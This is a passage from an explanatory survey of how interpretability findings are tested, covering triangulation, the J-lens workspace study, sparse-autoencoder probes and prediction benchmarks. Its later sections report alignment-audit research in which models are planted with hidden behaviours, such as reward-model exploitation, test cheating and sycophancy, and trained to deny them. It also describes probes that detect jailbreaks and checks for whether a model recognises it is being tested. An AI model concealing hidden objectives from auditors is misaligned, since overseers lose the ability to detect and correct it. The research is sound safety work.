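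Erramilli tested this on 32 combinations of layer and position in the small transformer with two hidden processes. Four of them accounted for 98.4 per cent of the total squared effect. Twelve grouped measurements were enough to estimate a map of the effects that correlated at 0.989 with the results of testing all 32 combinations separately. The map also predicted the results of new grouped interventions with an R-squared of 0.935. A standard regression that didn't assume only a few combinations matter needed 32 measurements to predict about as well.

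If two components matter only in combination, no sum of separate effects can describe their interaction, however many runs the researcher collects. Erramilli therefore added a term for every pair. In an artificial system with 64 components, this gave 2,080 possible terms, of which only four were real. Erramilli found those four with 64 to 72 grouped measurements, while testing every pair would have taken 2,016. Methods without pair terms never reached an R-squared of 0.5 on new interventions.

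This works only if few effects are large and the groups are varied enough to tell them apart. If two components always change together, the measurements can't show which one matters. The researcher also has to set aside some interventions for testing, because a wrong set of effects can fit the original runs well. Whether pair terms are needed also depends on which components the researcher chooses. In the compiled network that detects A followed by B, separate effects were enough when the list of components included the finished detector. When the list included only "the previous letter is A" and "the current letter is B", separate effects explained about half the variance and the pair term explained the rest.

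In GPT-2 small, Erramilli removed 239 subsets of the name movers, backup heads and negative heads. Adding up each group's separate effect predicted the results for unseen subsets with an R-squared of 0.75. Including a term for the interaction between name movers and negative heads raised this to 0.89, while a term for name movers and backup heads raised it only to 0.77. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a larger model, separate effects with a simple correction predicted the model's tendency to refuse requests with an R-squared of 0.98, and adding terms for pairwise interactions did not detectably improve the prediction.

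The tests on these two models show how to decide whether to include interactions, but they don't show a reduction in runs. GPT-2 small's three groups contain only 13 heads, which a researcher could test separately in far fewer than 239 runs. The reductions came in the small transformer and the artificial system, though Erramilli cites earlier work by Bair and others that used the same principle on attention heads in a pretrained model. Grouped runs are most useful when a researcher can't compute gradients, which approximate the effect of every component at once.

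## Combining several lines of evidence

A probe can recover information that a network never uses, ablation can miss a component that has a backup, and a swap along a trained direction can work through a normally dormant pathway. Because every method has weaknesses, researchers usually support a claim about a mechanism with several kinds of experiment. If the methods have unrelated weaknesses, they are unlikely to all give the same false answer.

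The philosopher William Wimsatt developed this argument in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981). He called a finding robust when people can reach it in several independent ways, and warned that it is easy to overestimate how independent those ways are. His example was a set of mathematical models that all seemed to show that natural selection between groups of organisms is too weak to matter much. A review found that the models shared simplifying assumptions that favoured this conclusion, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it had seemed.

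Munafò and Davey Smith (2018), in *Robust research needs many lines of evidence*, argue that replication is similarly limited because repeating a flawed design repeats the flaw. They recommend triangulation, which means deliberately choosing approaches with unrelated biases. Testing the sentiment probe on another thousand film reviews would be replication, whereas swapping values along the direction as the model reads about restaurants would come closer to triangulation.

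### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose a researcher gives a claim a 10 per cent probability, or odds of 1 to 9, and runs three tests. Each test is four times likelier to pass if the claim is true than if it is false. If the tests' errors are unrelated, each pass multiplies the odds by four:

$$\frac{1}{9}\times 4\times 4\times 4=\frac{64}{9},\qquad \text{probability}=\frac{64}{64+9}\approx 88\%$$

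If the tests share one source of error and always give the same result, three passes are worth no more than one:

$$\frac{1}{9}\times 4=\frac{4}{9},\qquad \text{probability}=\frac{4}{4+9}\approx 31\%$$

Most sets of tests fall somewhere in between, and even a small shared flaw can greatly weaken their combined evidence. Suppose each test passes 80 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 20 per cent if it is false. Suppose also that, when the claim is false, there is a 5 per cent chance that a shared flaw, such as a badly chosen set of prompts, makes all three tests pass. A false claim then passes all three tests 5.4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.8 per cent if the errors were unrelated. Three passes now raise the probability that the claim is true to only 51 per cent.

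Failures also count as evidence. If the errors are unrelated and the pass rates are the same, two passes and one failure leave the probability at 31 per cent, because the failure cancels one of the passes.

The factor of four also depends on which alternative explanation the claim is compared with. If a pass is just as likely under the most plausible rival explanation as under the claim, passing the test doesn't help the researcher choose between them, however accurate the measurement is.

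### Measures that should disagree

Psychologists faced a similar problem when measuring traits such as anxiety with questionnaires and ratings. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits with several methods and comparing all the correlations. Convergent validity requires different measures of the same trait to agree. Discriminant validity requires measures of different traits to agree less, even when they use the same method.

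For example, a researcher scores 400 sentences for sentiment and formality, using both a probe and a dictionary feature for each. The two sentiment scores have a correlation of 0.55. The two probes' scores for sentiment and formality correlate even more strongly, at 0.70, although people's ratings of the same sentences show almost no relation between the two qualities. The probes may be responding mainly to something else, such as sentence length. If the researcher had measured only sentiment, the correlation of 0.55 would have looked encouraging and this problem would have gone unnoticed.

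A well-known experiment shows why discriminant tests matter. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, described it in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025. In 2022, Meng and colleagues changed a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also gave directions to Rome when asked how to reach the tower, so answers to two kinds of question seemed to confirm that the edit had replaced the old fact.

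The edit could also have produced both results by merely adding a very strong association with Rome and leaving the old fact in place. To tell the two explanations apart, later researchers asked the model a question whose answer should not have changed. When a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answered "Rome". The distinction matters because people who think they have deleted dangerous knowledge from a model may only have suppressed it.

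### How tests come to share errors

Experiments can look very different and still depend on the same prompts, dictionary, model or labeller.

| What the tests share | How they can all be wrong together | A change that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | A probe, a patch and a steering test all respond to emotional words in film reviews | Sentences whose emotional words conflict with their verdict |
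| Dictionary | A feature mixes two concepts, so its label, its place in a circuit and its ablation effect all mislead | Directions found without the dictionary |
| Model | The result reflects a quirk of one training run | Other seeds and other developers' models |
| Labeller | The person or AI model that named a feature also judges whether the results fit the name | Raters who don't know the hypothesis, or an outcome that needs no judgement |

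When a researcher intervenes along a probe's own direction, the result is not fully independent of the probe. The network computes the effect, but any flaws in the probe's training data still affect the direction. Researchers can also create agreement by reporting only the methods that agree. If someone tries eight methods and reports the three that agree, the evidence is much weaker than if they had chosen those three in advance.

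### Curve detectors

*Curve Detectors* (2020), by Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, was an early interpretability study that deliberately combined different kinds of evidence. They argued that ten neurons in one layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 each respond to curves in a particular range of orientations. The group presented five main lines of evidence across this study and related work.

| Evidence | What it adds | Remaining weakness |
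|---|---|---|
| Images that a computer optimises to activate a neuron | Shows the preferred pattern without relying on a collection of photographs | The optimum may be unlike anything the neuron normally receives |
| Photographs sorted by activation and labelled by hand | Shows what activates the neuron in practice | Depends on a person's judgement of what counts as a curve |
| Drawn curves with different radii and orientations | Separates curves from the objects that usually contain them | Drawings are much simpler than photographs |
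| Weights connecting the neuron to earlier ones | Shows how the network could compute the response | Relies on the labels of the earlier neurons |
| Weights that the researchers wrote themselves | Tests whether they understood the computation well enough to rebuild it | A similar response could come from a different computation |

These lines of evidence share fewer errors than most. A misleading set of photographs would not affect the results from drawn curves, and neither set of images would explain why the weights from earlier line-detecting neurons are arranged around a curve. Hu and colleagues cite later evidence that optimised images can show compelling structure that has little to do with a network's computation, but the case for curve detectors would be only slightly weaker without those images.

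The lines of evidence still all came from one network, although the group found similar neurons in other image classifiers. Some observations also fitted the account poorly. The label was much less reliable for weak activations than for strong ones, and the researchers had no good explanation for why the neurons responded to sets of lines running across the curve. The study also had an advantage that research on language models rarely has, because researchers can set the radius of a curve far more precisely than the sentiment of a sentence.

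### Attribution graphs

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic combined feature attribution with interventions to study the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a replacement for the model's MLPs that used about 30 million dictionary features. For a single prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and drew the results as a diagram called an attribution graph. They used the graph to form hypotheses, which they tested by intervening on the original model.

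Their best-known prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained one route from "Dallas" through features for Texas to the answer, "Austin", and a more direct route that skipped the Texas features. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the original model answered "Sacramento".

The intervention adds considerable evidence, because an error in the replacement model could produce a spurious route in the graph but could not by itself make the original model answer "Sacramento". However, the hypothesis and the directions used to test it came from the same dictionary. If the "California" features already contained some information about Sacramento, the swap could succeed even if the model never used the state as an intermediate step.

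The replacement was also inexact. In a smaller model that the team used to develop the method, its top prediction matched the original's only about half the time. For each graph, the researchers therefore added correction terms to make the output match, but these terms had no interpretation. The researchers also held attention patterns fixed, so the graphs did not explain why a head attended to one word rather than another. They estimated that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

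In the same study, when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, the graph showed one pathway estimating the sum and another computing its last digit. But when asked how it had done the addition, the model described the school method of carrying the one. This explanation probably came from text about arithmetic, so it would have been poor support for the graph even if the two had agreed.

### Words that a model is disposed to say

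A larger study from Anthropic shows both how much several lines of evidence can add and how hard it is to keep them independent. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer $\ell$, it measures how a slight change in the residual stream $h$ at one token affects the final layer at that token and later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts:

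$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The researchers multiply an activation by $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's usual final step, which gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. The activation tends to make the model output the highest-scoring words, now or later. Each word also has its own direction in each layer. The J-space is the set of points that can be built from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

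They claim that the J-space works somewhat like the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness, a small store of information that many mental processes can use. Their claim is about what the representations do, and they take no position on whether models have experiences.

Much of the evidence comes from experiments that swap one concept for another in a model's activations. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" scored highly in the middle layers, though it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers exchanged the activation's values along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, swaps produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

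As with "Sacramento", the "spider" direction might contain some information about the number eight. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. If the spider swap worked only by changing the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The spider swap took effect about 17 per cent earlier, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it computes the number.

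The researchers also built concept directions without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts about each concept. They split each direction into a part that lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The remainder contained between 85 and 94 per cent of the variance, but the reproducible part had most of the effect.

| What the researchers swapped | New item among the five likeliest when the model names its choice | New answer ranked first on two-step questions |
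|---|---|---|
| Lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept direction inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept direction | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant lens values held at normal | 0% | 6% |

This makes it unlikely that any representation of a concept would have worked as well. It isn't fully independent evidence, though, because the researchers used the lens to split the directions.

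### Effects and non-effects of the J-space

The most useful discriminant test used short passages in Spanish. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" made the model name French as the language and Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. A swap that merely disrupted the model's handling of language should have affected those last two tasks too. The same pattern appeared across eight passages.

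In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at each token across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a text barely changed. The model also became much worse at translating, summarising and writing sonnets. They conclude that the model needs the J-space for flexible reasoning but not for automatic processing.

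The tasks on which performance held up also mostly let the model choose from given options or copy from the text, while those on which it fell mostly required the model to produce its own words. Removing directions defined by words could harm performance on the second group for that reason alone. The results on mathematics problems count against this explanation, because performance fell much less when the model wrote out its steps. But the researchers acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space, and a discriminant test is much weaker if they classify a task as automatic only after seeing that performance held up.

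The method also failed often. The researchers tested whether many processes could use the same representation by applying identical swaps to questions about countries, months, animals and number words. Replacing "France" with "China", for example, should change the capital, language and continent accordingly. Only 76 of 192 swaps (40 per cent) produced the intended answer, and doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. Failures were concentrated where the original concept had scored weakly on the lens, especially among number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may fail to find the directions it uses for them. If researchers can use either explanation to dismiss a failed swap, a successful swap is weaker evidence, unless they first set a minimum lens score above which they expect swaps to work.

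### Evidence from outside the lens

Anthropic published responses from outside researchers in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, objected that an early draft had not shown "ignition", the abrupt, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. They suggested presenting inputs of graded strength.

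In the final study, researchers blended the input embeddings of two country names in varying proportions and tracked the activation at each layer, without using the lens. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions. From about 38 per cent of the way through the model, it switched sharply from one country to the other as the proportions changed. The lens begins to give meaningful words at roughly the same depth, so the experiment is separate evidence for a boundary there, but it doesn't show that a workspace lies beyond it.

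Nanda's commentary in the same collection is largely favourable. He considered the evidence overwhelming that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory, but was less convinced by the finer claims about its structure. He was particularly impressed that, for multi-step arithmetic, directions computed from average activations, without using the lens, had their effects in the same layers where the lens showed the intermediate results.

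Nanda and two junior researchers also tried the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from another developer. They report replicating the core claims, but the details are mixed:

- Swaps changed which item the model named, though only weakly.
- Tests involving several languages and misspelled words replicated.
- Swapping the intermediate step in two-step questions worked to some extent, but swapping the answer always worked better.
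- The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, perhaps because of mistakes by the researchers or the model's weaker abilities.

The two-step question result matters most, because the Qwen experiment did not rule out the rival explanation that the timing test had ruled out in Claude. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and involved pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. The poetry result also makes an earlier agreement between two methods less conclusive. Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku and the J-lens in Claude Sonnet 4.5 had both suggested that the models choose a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it. The methods find directions in very different ways, but both models came from Anthropic.

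The neuroscientist Erik Hoel was much more critical. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* (The Intrinsic Perspective), he argued that no control in the study could answer his objection, because he objected to the J-space itself, on which everything else depends. He mainly criticized using the J-space to track consciousness. His objection goes too far as a criticism of the evidence about mechanisms, because the blended country names and the average-activation directions did not come from the lens. But it applies to most of the other experiments, which are less independent than one might assume from how many there are.

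*Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory*, a newsletter article about the dispute, also reports Hoel's point that an older method, the logit lens, captures much of the same structure as the J-lens. The logit lens applies the model's final scoring step to earlier layers without the correction $J_\ell$. Both lenses use the same final step, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Nanda makes a similar point about the J-lens and a method that describes activations in sentences. It helps somewhat when both methods indicate that a model has recognised a test, but both rely on the structure of the model's word embeddings.

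*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes a more specific shared bias, in which averaging favours directions whose effects grow through the layers and stay consistent across tokens and contexts, although this preference may be weak, especially near the output. Gurnee and colleagues had earlier reported that the lens's top words persist across neighbouring tokens and that many later components can read lens directions. Both findings are reasonable signs of a workspace, but a method that selects for consistency might find such directions even if the model had no distinct workspace.

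### Attention heads that passed three tests

In *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Philip Quirke asked whether attention heads that pass several standard tests actually carry the operation a question calls for. In one case, he asked the model Qwen2.5-7B questions about adding and subtracting hours.

Ablating five selected heads made the correct answers to one kind of question about 6.5 times less probable on average, and those to any other kind at most 1.6 times less probable. For the types of computation Quirke studied in this model, a classifier could identify the type from the selected heads' activations with 77 to 91 per cent accuracy. He then ablated the leading head and restored its normal activation only while the model processed the question. This repaired 82 per cent of the damage, compared with 6 per cent when he restored it only during the answer.

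The head seems to carry general information about the question its activation came from, rather than an instruction such as "add". When Quirke moved the activation from an addition question to a matching subtraction question, the answer to the addition question became about 3.4 times as probable. That result is consistent with an "add" instruction. But when both questions required the same operation, moving the activation had a larger effect, making the first question's answer about 3.8 times as probable. Options that were impossible or merely had the right format also became more probable.

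Quirke's summary lists eight heads or groups of heads, across three models, that passed the ablation, decoding and repair tests while the model read the question. None passed the transfer test. In some cases, moving the activation had almost no effect, and in others the controls changed just as much.

The three earlier tests have quite different weaknesses, so all three are unlikely to have passed by mistake. But they don't distinguish a head that carries the operation from one that maintains general context. In both cases, removing the head should hurt performance, restoring it should repair the damage, and its output should contain readable information. If both explanations predict these passes equally well, and the probability that the head carries the operation rather than general context was 10 per cent before the tests, it is still 10 per cent afterwards.

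The transfer test also has limits. Quirke ran the full version on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. In his positive controls, a similar intervention could supply a missing instruction, raising success from 27 to 80 per cent on prompts that left the task unclear. It never overrode an explicit instruction to do something else, and his test of the attention heads was closer to this second case. An override worked in one of three small networks trained for the purpose, and the other two had not formed a suitable representation to test.

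A head might therefore help select addition yet fail to transfer it, because the word "before" in the subtraction question still influences the rest of the network. Quirke's results are better evidence that the first three tests don't establish a head's role than that no head has such a role. He does not claim that these models lack transferable operations.

### Correcting an instrument without a better one

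Interpretability researchers have no trusted instrument to check their other instruments against. Scientists once had the same problem with temperature, as the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they had to know its temperature, which required a thermometer that was already reliable.

They solved this problem gradually. They first relied on their sense of hot and cold, which was good enough to show that liquids in glass tubes usually rise when things get hotter. They could then use the tubes to correct that sense. Lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold water, but the liquid in the tube stands at the same height. Boiling water seemed to offer a fixed point for a scale, but experimenters found that its temperature varied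 with the vessel and other conditions, so they used the steam instead.

In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer without knowing the true temperature, by testing whether instruments of the same type agreed with one another. At high temperatures, mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by several degrees, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely. This was a good reason to prefer air thermometers, though it didn't prove they were right. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then developed a definition of temperature that did not depend on any particular substance, which scientists could use to correct gas thermometers. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Each round uses imperfect instruments and provisional theory to improve both.

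Interpretability researchers began by labelling single neurons, then turned to sparse autoencoders because many neurons responded to several unrelated things. In at least one case, the new method kept what the old one had got right and added to it. Cammarata and colleagues had found curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the same network and found more curve detectors, for orientations those neurons did not cover.

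The autoencoders then failed a test much like Regnault's, because dictionaries trained from different seeds differed in their individual features, though less in the subspaces they covered. Hu and colleagues treat this as a reason to change what researchers study. They describe a similar sequence in neuroscience, where researchers moved from studying single selective neurons to studying populations of neurons, and then to how the activity of those populations changes over time.

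The comparison with thermometry is less reassuring in other respects. Rival thermometers usually gave readings a few degrees apart but ranked objects in the same order from cold to hot, whereas rival dictionaries can yield different sets of concepts for the same network. Thermometry also had fixed points that anyone could reproduce. Networks with planted mechanisms could serve as fixed points, but nobody knows how closely they resemble networks that learn their own mechanisms.

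A newer tool does not always replace an older one. In the July 2025 interview, Wiblin summarised Nanda's view that autoencoders had been the field's biggest bet and had not met early expectations, while simple probes had done surprisingly well. By then researchers knew much more about how probes can mislead, so using them again was not simply a return to earlier practice.

The J-lens is already going through the same process. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), which appeared a month after the original study, reports that a small share of the pairs of token positions accounts for most of the strength of the lens's averages. It treats the rest as noise and proposes leaving them out, which could make the lens more accurate but could also remove weak effects that the model relies on. More readable word lists would not show which had happened, since the filter might produce them in either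 case. Researchers would need to test the filtered lens on something the filter wasn't designed to improve, such as the number-word swaps that mostly failed.

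## Testing an explanation by prediction and practical use

Researchers usually adjust an explanation until it fits their experiments, so a good fit to those experiments is weak evidence that the explanation is right. Correct predictions about things that weren't used to build the explanation are better evidence. For example, an explanation might predict the network's behaviour on a new kind of input, the effect of an untried intervention, or a failure nobody has seen.

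Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google, to explain a program with a function that picks random numbers. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns a number from 2 to 11, but the model's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9. The range was wrong in 26 of 30 answers. One possible explanation is that the names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", caused the error. If so, renaming them "a" and "b" should remove the error without changing what the program does. After the change, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. If the model had just been bad at the arithmetic, the new names should have made little difference.

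### Setting up the comparison

A correct prediction is less impressive if a much simpler method would have made it too. A fair test therefore has four steps:

1. Write down the prediction in advance, as in the confirming runs described earlier.
2. Set aside the test data before developing the explanation. Use separate validation data to choose settings, and use the test data once.
3. Name the simplest competing method, such as a linear probe or just asking the model, and put as much effort into tuning it.
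4. Run both methods on the same cases and report the difference with its uncertainty.

Suppose an explanation correctly predicts a model's answer on 330 of 400 new prompts, and a simple rule does so on 318. On 26 prompts only the explanation is right, and on 14 only the rule is. The explanation's advantage is then

$$\frac{26-14}{400}\;\pm\;1.96\times\frac{\sqrt{26+14-(26-14)^2/400}}{400}\;=\;0.030\pm0.031$$

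The interval just includes zero, so the researcher can't yet claim that the explanation predicts better than the rule, even though it is right 82.5 per cent of the time.

### Sparse-autoencoder probes and plain probes

Sparse autoencoders have had the most thorough tests of this kind. If an autoencoder's dictionary entries correspond to the concepts a model uses, a probe that uses only a few entries should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data than a probe that uses every activation.

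Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. They used activations from Gemma-2-9B and compared autoencoder probes with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on the test data, once with only the ordinary methods available and once with the autoencoder probes added. Choosing the method on validation data prevents the common mistake of trying many autoencoders and reporting whichever does best on the test data.

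With plenty of balanced training data, the procedure picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Autoencoder probes also did not improve average performance when training examples were scarce or when one class was much rarer than the other. In direct comparisons, logistic regression did better on average than autoencoder probes when labels were wrong or when test data differed from the training data.

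Testing a label on a new kind of input can show that it is too broad. An entry labelled "mentions of living rooms" identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64. The entry responded to the English phrase rather than to mentions of living rooms in general.

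Earlier work at Anthropic had reported that autoencoder probes had a small advantage on one dataset when they used information from every token instead of only the last. When Kantamneni and colleagues made this change, the share of tasks on which autoencoder probes beat ordinary probes rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent, but the ordinary probes were still reading only the last token. The share fell to 8.7 per cent once the ordinary probes could also combine tokens. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team's post about the project, describes this as a recurring pattern in which promising results disappeared when they looked hard for a strong baseline.

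In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results on a more practically important task, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks (instructions designed to get round a model's safeguards). They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with different jailbreaks.

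Plain linear probes were nearly perfect even on the new prompts. A probe using a single autoencoder entry couldn't fit the training data. Probes using about 20 entries could, but they did clearly worse on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. From this and other work, the team concluded that it should make research on improving autoencoders a lower priority.

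Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected to part of this interpretation in an online discussion of the report. He argued that even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into meaningful concepts might not give better sparse probes, because a classifier that relies on a few concepts doesn't necessarily generalise better. His objection is fair for the sparse probes, but it doesn't explain why linear probes also did worse on new prompts when they received the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations. The reconstruction had evidently lost information relevant to harmful intent.

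Another reply is that autoencoders are better suited to discovering concepts than to detecting known ones. A linear probe needs labelled examples of a concept somebody has already thought of, whereas an autoencoder might find an unexpected one. Smith and colleagues used theirs to find accidental formatting differences between their harmful and harmless prompts, which they removed before the comparison. Removing them may also have helped the linear probes, which could otherwise have learned those differences.

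Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries. One entry in the autoencoder's dictionary seemed to separate human writing from ChatGPT's but responded mainly to punctuation. This led them to notice that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. Through another entry, they found wrong labels in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. But logistic regression could have revealed both problems. The autoencoder's remaining advantage was partly convenience, since somebody had already labelled its entries.

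### Predicting what a model will do

One commenter in the same discussion suggested that a fairer test would be whether an autoencoder helps someone predict the model's behaviour. The model's own concept of harm might differ slightly from the dataset's. An autoencoder that found the model's concept would then score worse than a probe trained on the dataset's, but knowing the model's concept should still help with prediction.

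Karvonen and colleagues tested something close to this. They collected surprising answers from language models, edited the prompts, and measured how often the behaviour occurred before and after each edit. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, then had to predict which edits made a large difference. It saw either the conversation alone or the conversation plus one of three tools that read the model's activations:

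- a sparse autoencoder with labelled entries
- an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in sentences

None of the tools helped. Across 1,294 predictions about Gemma-3-27B, they changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the settings, and every confidence interval included zero. The tools often detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever a causal link between them. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly described such a link for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that mattered.

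The researchers did not let the tools change activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment whose outcome Opus was supposed to predict. The result is therefore evidence against three ways of reading activations, but it does not show whether patching or steering would help.

Karvonen and colleagues also questioned whether a tool's discoveries are good evidence of its value. The developers of the natural-language autoencoder had published four cases in which it suggested why a model behaved strangely. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because some of its training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause. In every case, the published cause was among the model's first three guesses at least 60 per cent of the time. Four cases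 are very few, and people who already know the cause may hint at it when they describe the behaviour. But the test shows that when an internal tool suggests a plausible hypothesis, a person might have guessed it without the tool.

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) found that some internal measurements do improve predictions. The study trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. Some models learned to give the true reason for their decisions, some a false reason, and some no reason. An AI system saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without extra information, and predicted the rest. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

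| Extra information | Models that give no reason | Models that give the true reason | Models that give a false reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP (relevance patching) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When models gave their true reasons, asking them worked best. When they didn't, the two gradient-based methods helped most, while autoencoder features and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. The gradient methods seem to have worked because their scores depended heavily on whether a fact was part of the rule. The output of some other tools mainly reflected which facts were in the prompt.

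Zhong and colleagues designed the study around a problem they call the elicitation confounder. Someone who uses an internal tool while also questioning the model may credit the tool with what the questioning revealed. They prove a limit on how much a tool can really add. Let $D$ be the decisions already seen, $V$ the model's stated reason, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's decision on it. For an ideal predictor,

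$$\text{gain in accuracy from } W \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

where $I$ is the information about the decision that the tool provides beyond everything else. If $I$ is 0.02 (in natural units), accuracy can rise by at most 10 percentage points, and if it is zero, the tool can't help at all.

Real predictors can miss information in the examples, so a tool can also help by pointing it out. A simple program that looked for decision trees consistent with the same ten examples scored 78.5 per cent on models that gave false reasons, almost the same as RelP. The program had the advantage of knowing that the rules were decision trees, but its score still suggests that the AI system without tools was making poor use of the examples. Part of RelP's advantage might therefore disappear with a better predictor.

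### Searching for planted behaviour

In an alignment audit, investigators look for hidden objectives or behaviours in a model. To test auditing methods, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of four teams succeeded in a 2025 exercise by Marks and others, where the model's hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the system that rated its answers.

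That success rate doesn't show how much any one tool contributed. Marks later said that searching the training data by meaning, which doesn't require access to the model's activations, was also a good baseline in the exercise. Four teams are also too few for a comparison of tools, and nobody can repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave it 56 models to audit. Each model had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and had learned not to admit it. The investigator could always chat with the model and, in most conditions, had one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

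With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. With the most effective tool, which was not an internal one, it succeeded in 58.0 per cent. That tool used another AI model to write varied openings, which the audited model then continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

Whether the internal tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the audited models. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder form of training against confessing. On models trained more strongly against confessing, the tools lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. One tool, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty, reduced overall success to 22.3 per cent. The altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted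 time on these false confessions.

Sparse autoencoders helped in some cases. With a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone and in 8 using autoencoder features. But it succeeded in 15 when it could have another AI model write the opening words of the audited model's answers. In another model, which cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder picked out features for test specifications, but the investigator still failed to work out what the model was doing. These success rates depend on both the tool and the investigator, so a better investigator might get more from the same features.

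Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find with internal tools. Karvonen and colleagues point out that narrow training often leaves traces unrelated to the current prompt. If a model has been trained to conceal a secret word, for example, an investigator can look for active concepts that appear nowhere in the conversation. That strategy would not have explained the mistake about random numbers, because the cause of the mistake was in the prompt.

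### Internal measurements in system cards

Developers have begun to use these tools in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic used them in its system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) to investigate questions that can't be settled by reading what the model writes. These include whether a model recognises, without saying so, that it is being tested, and whether it is thinking about how a grader will score its answer. Nobody has an independent answer to check the results against, and Anthropic mostly hedges in the cards about how far to trust the tools.

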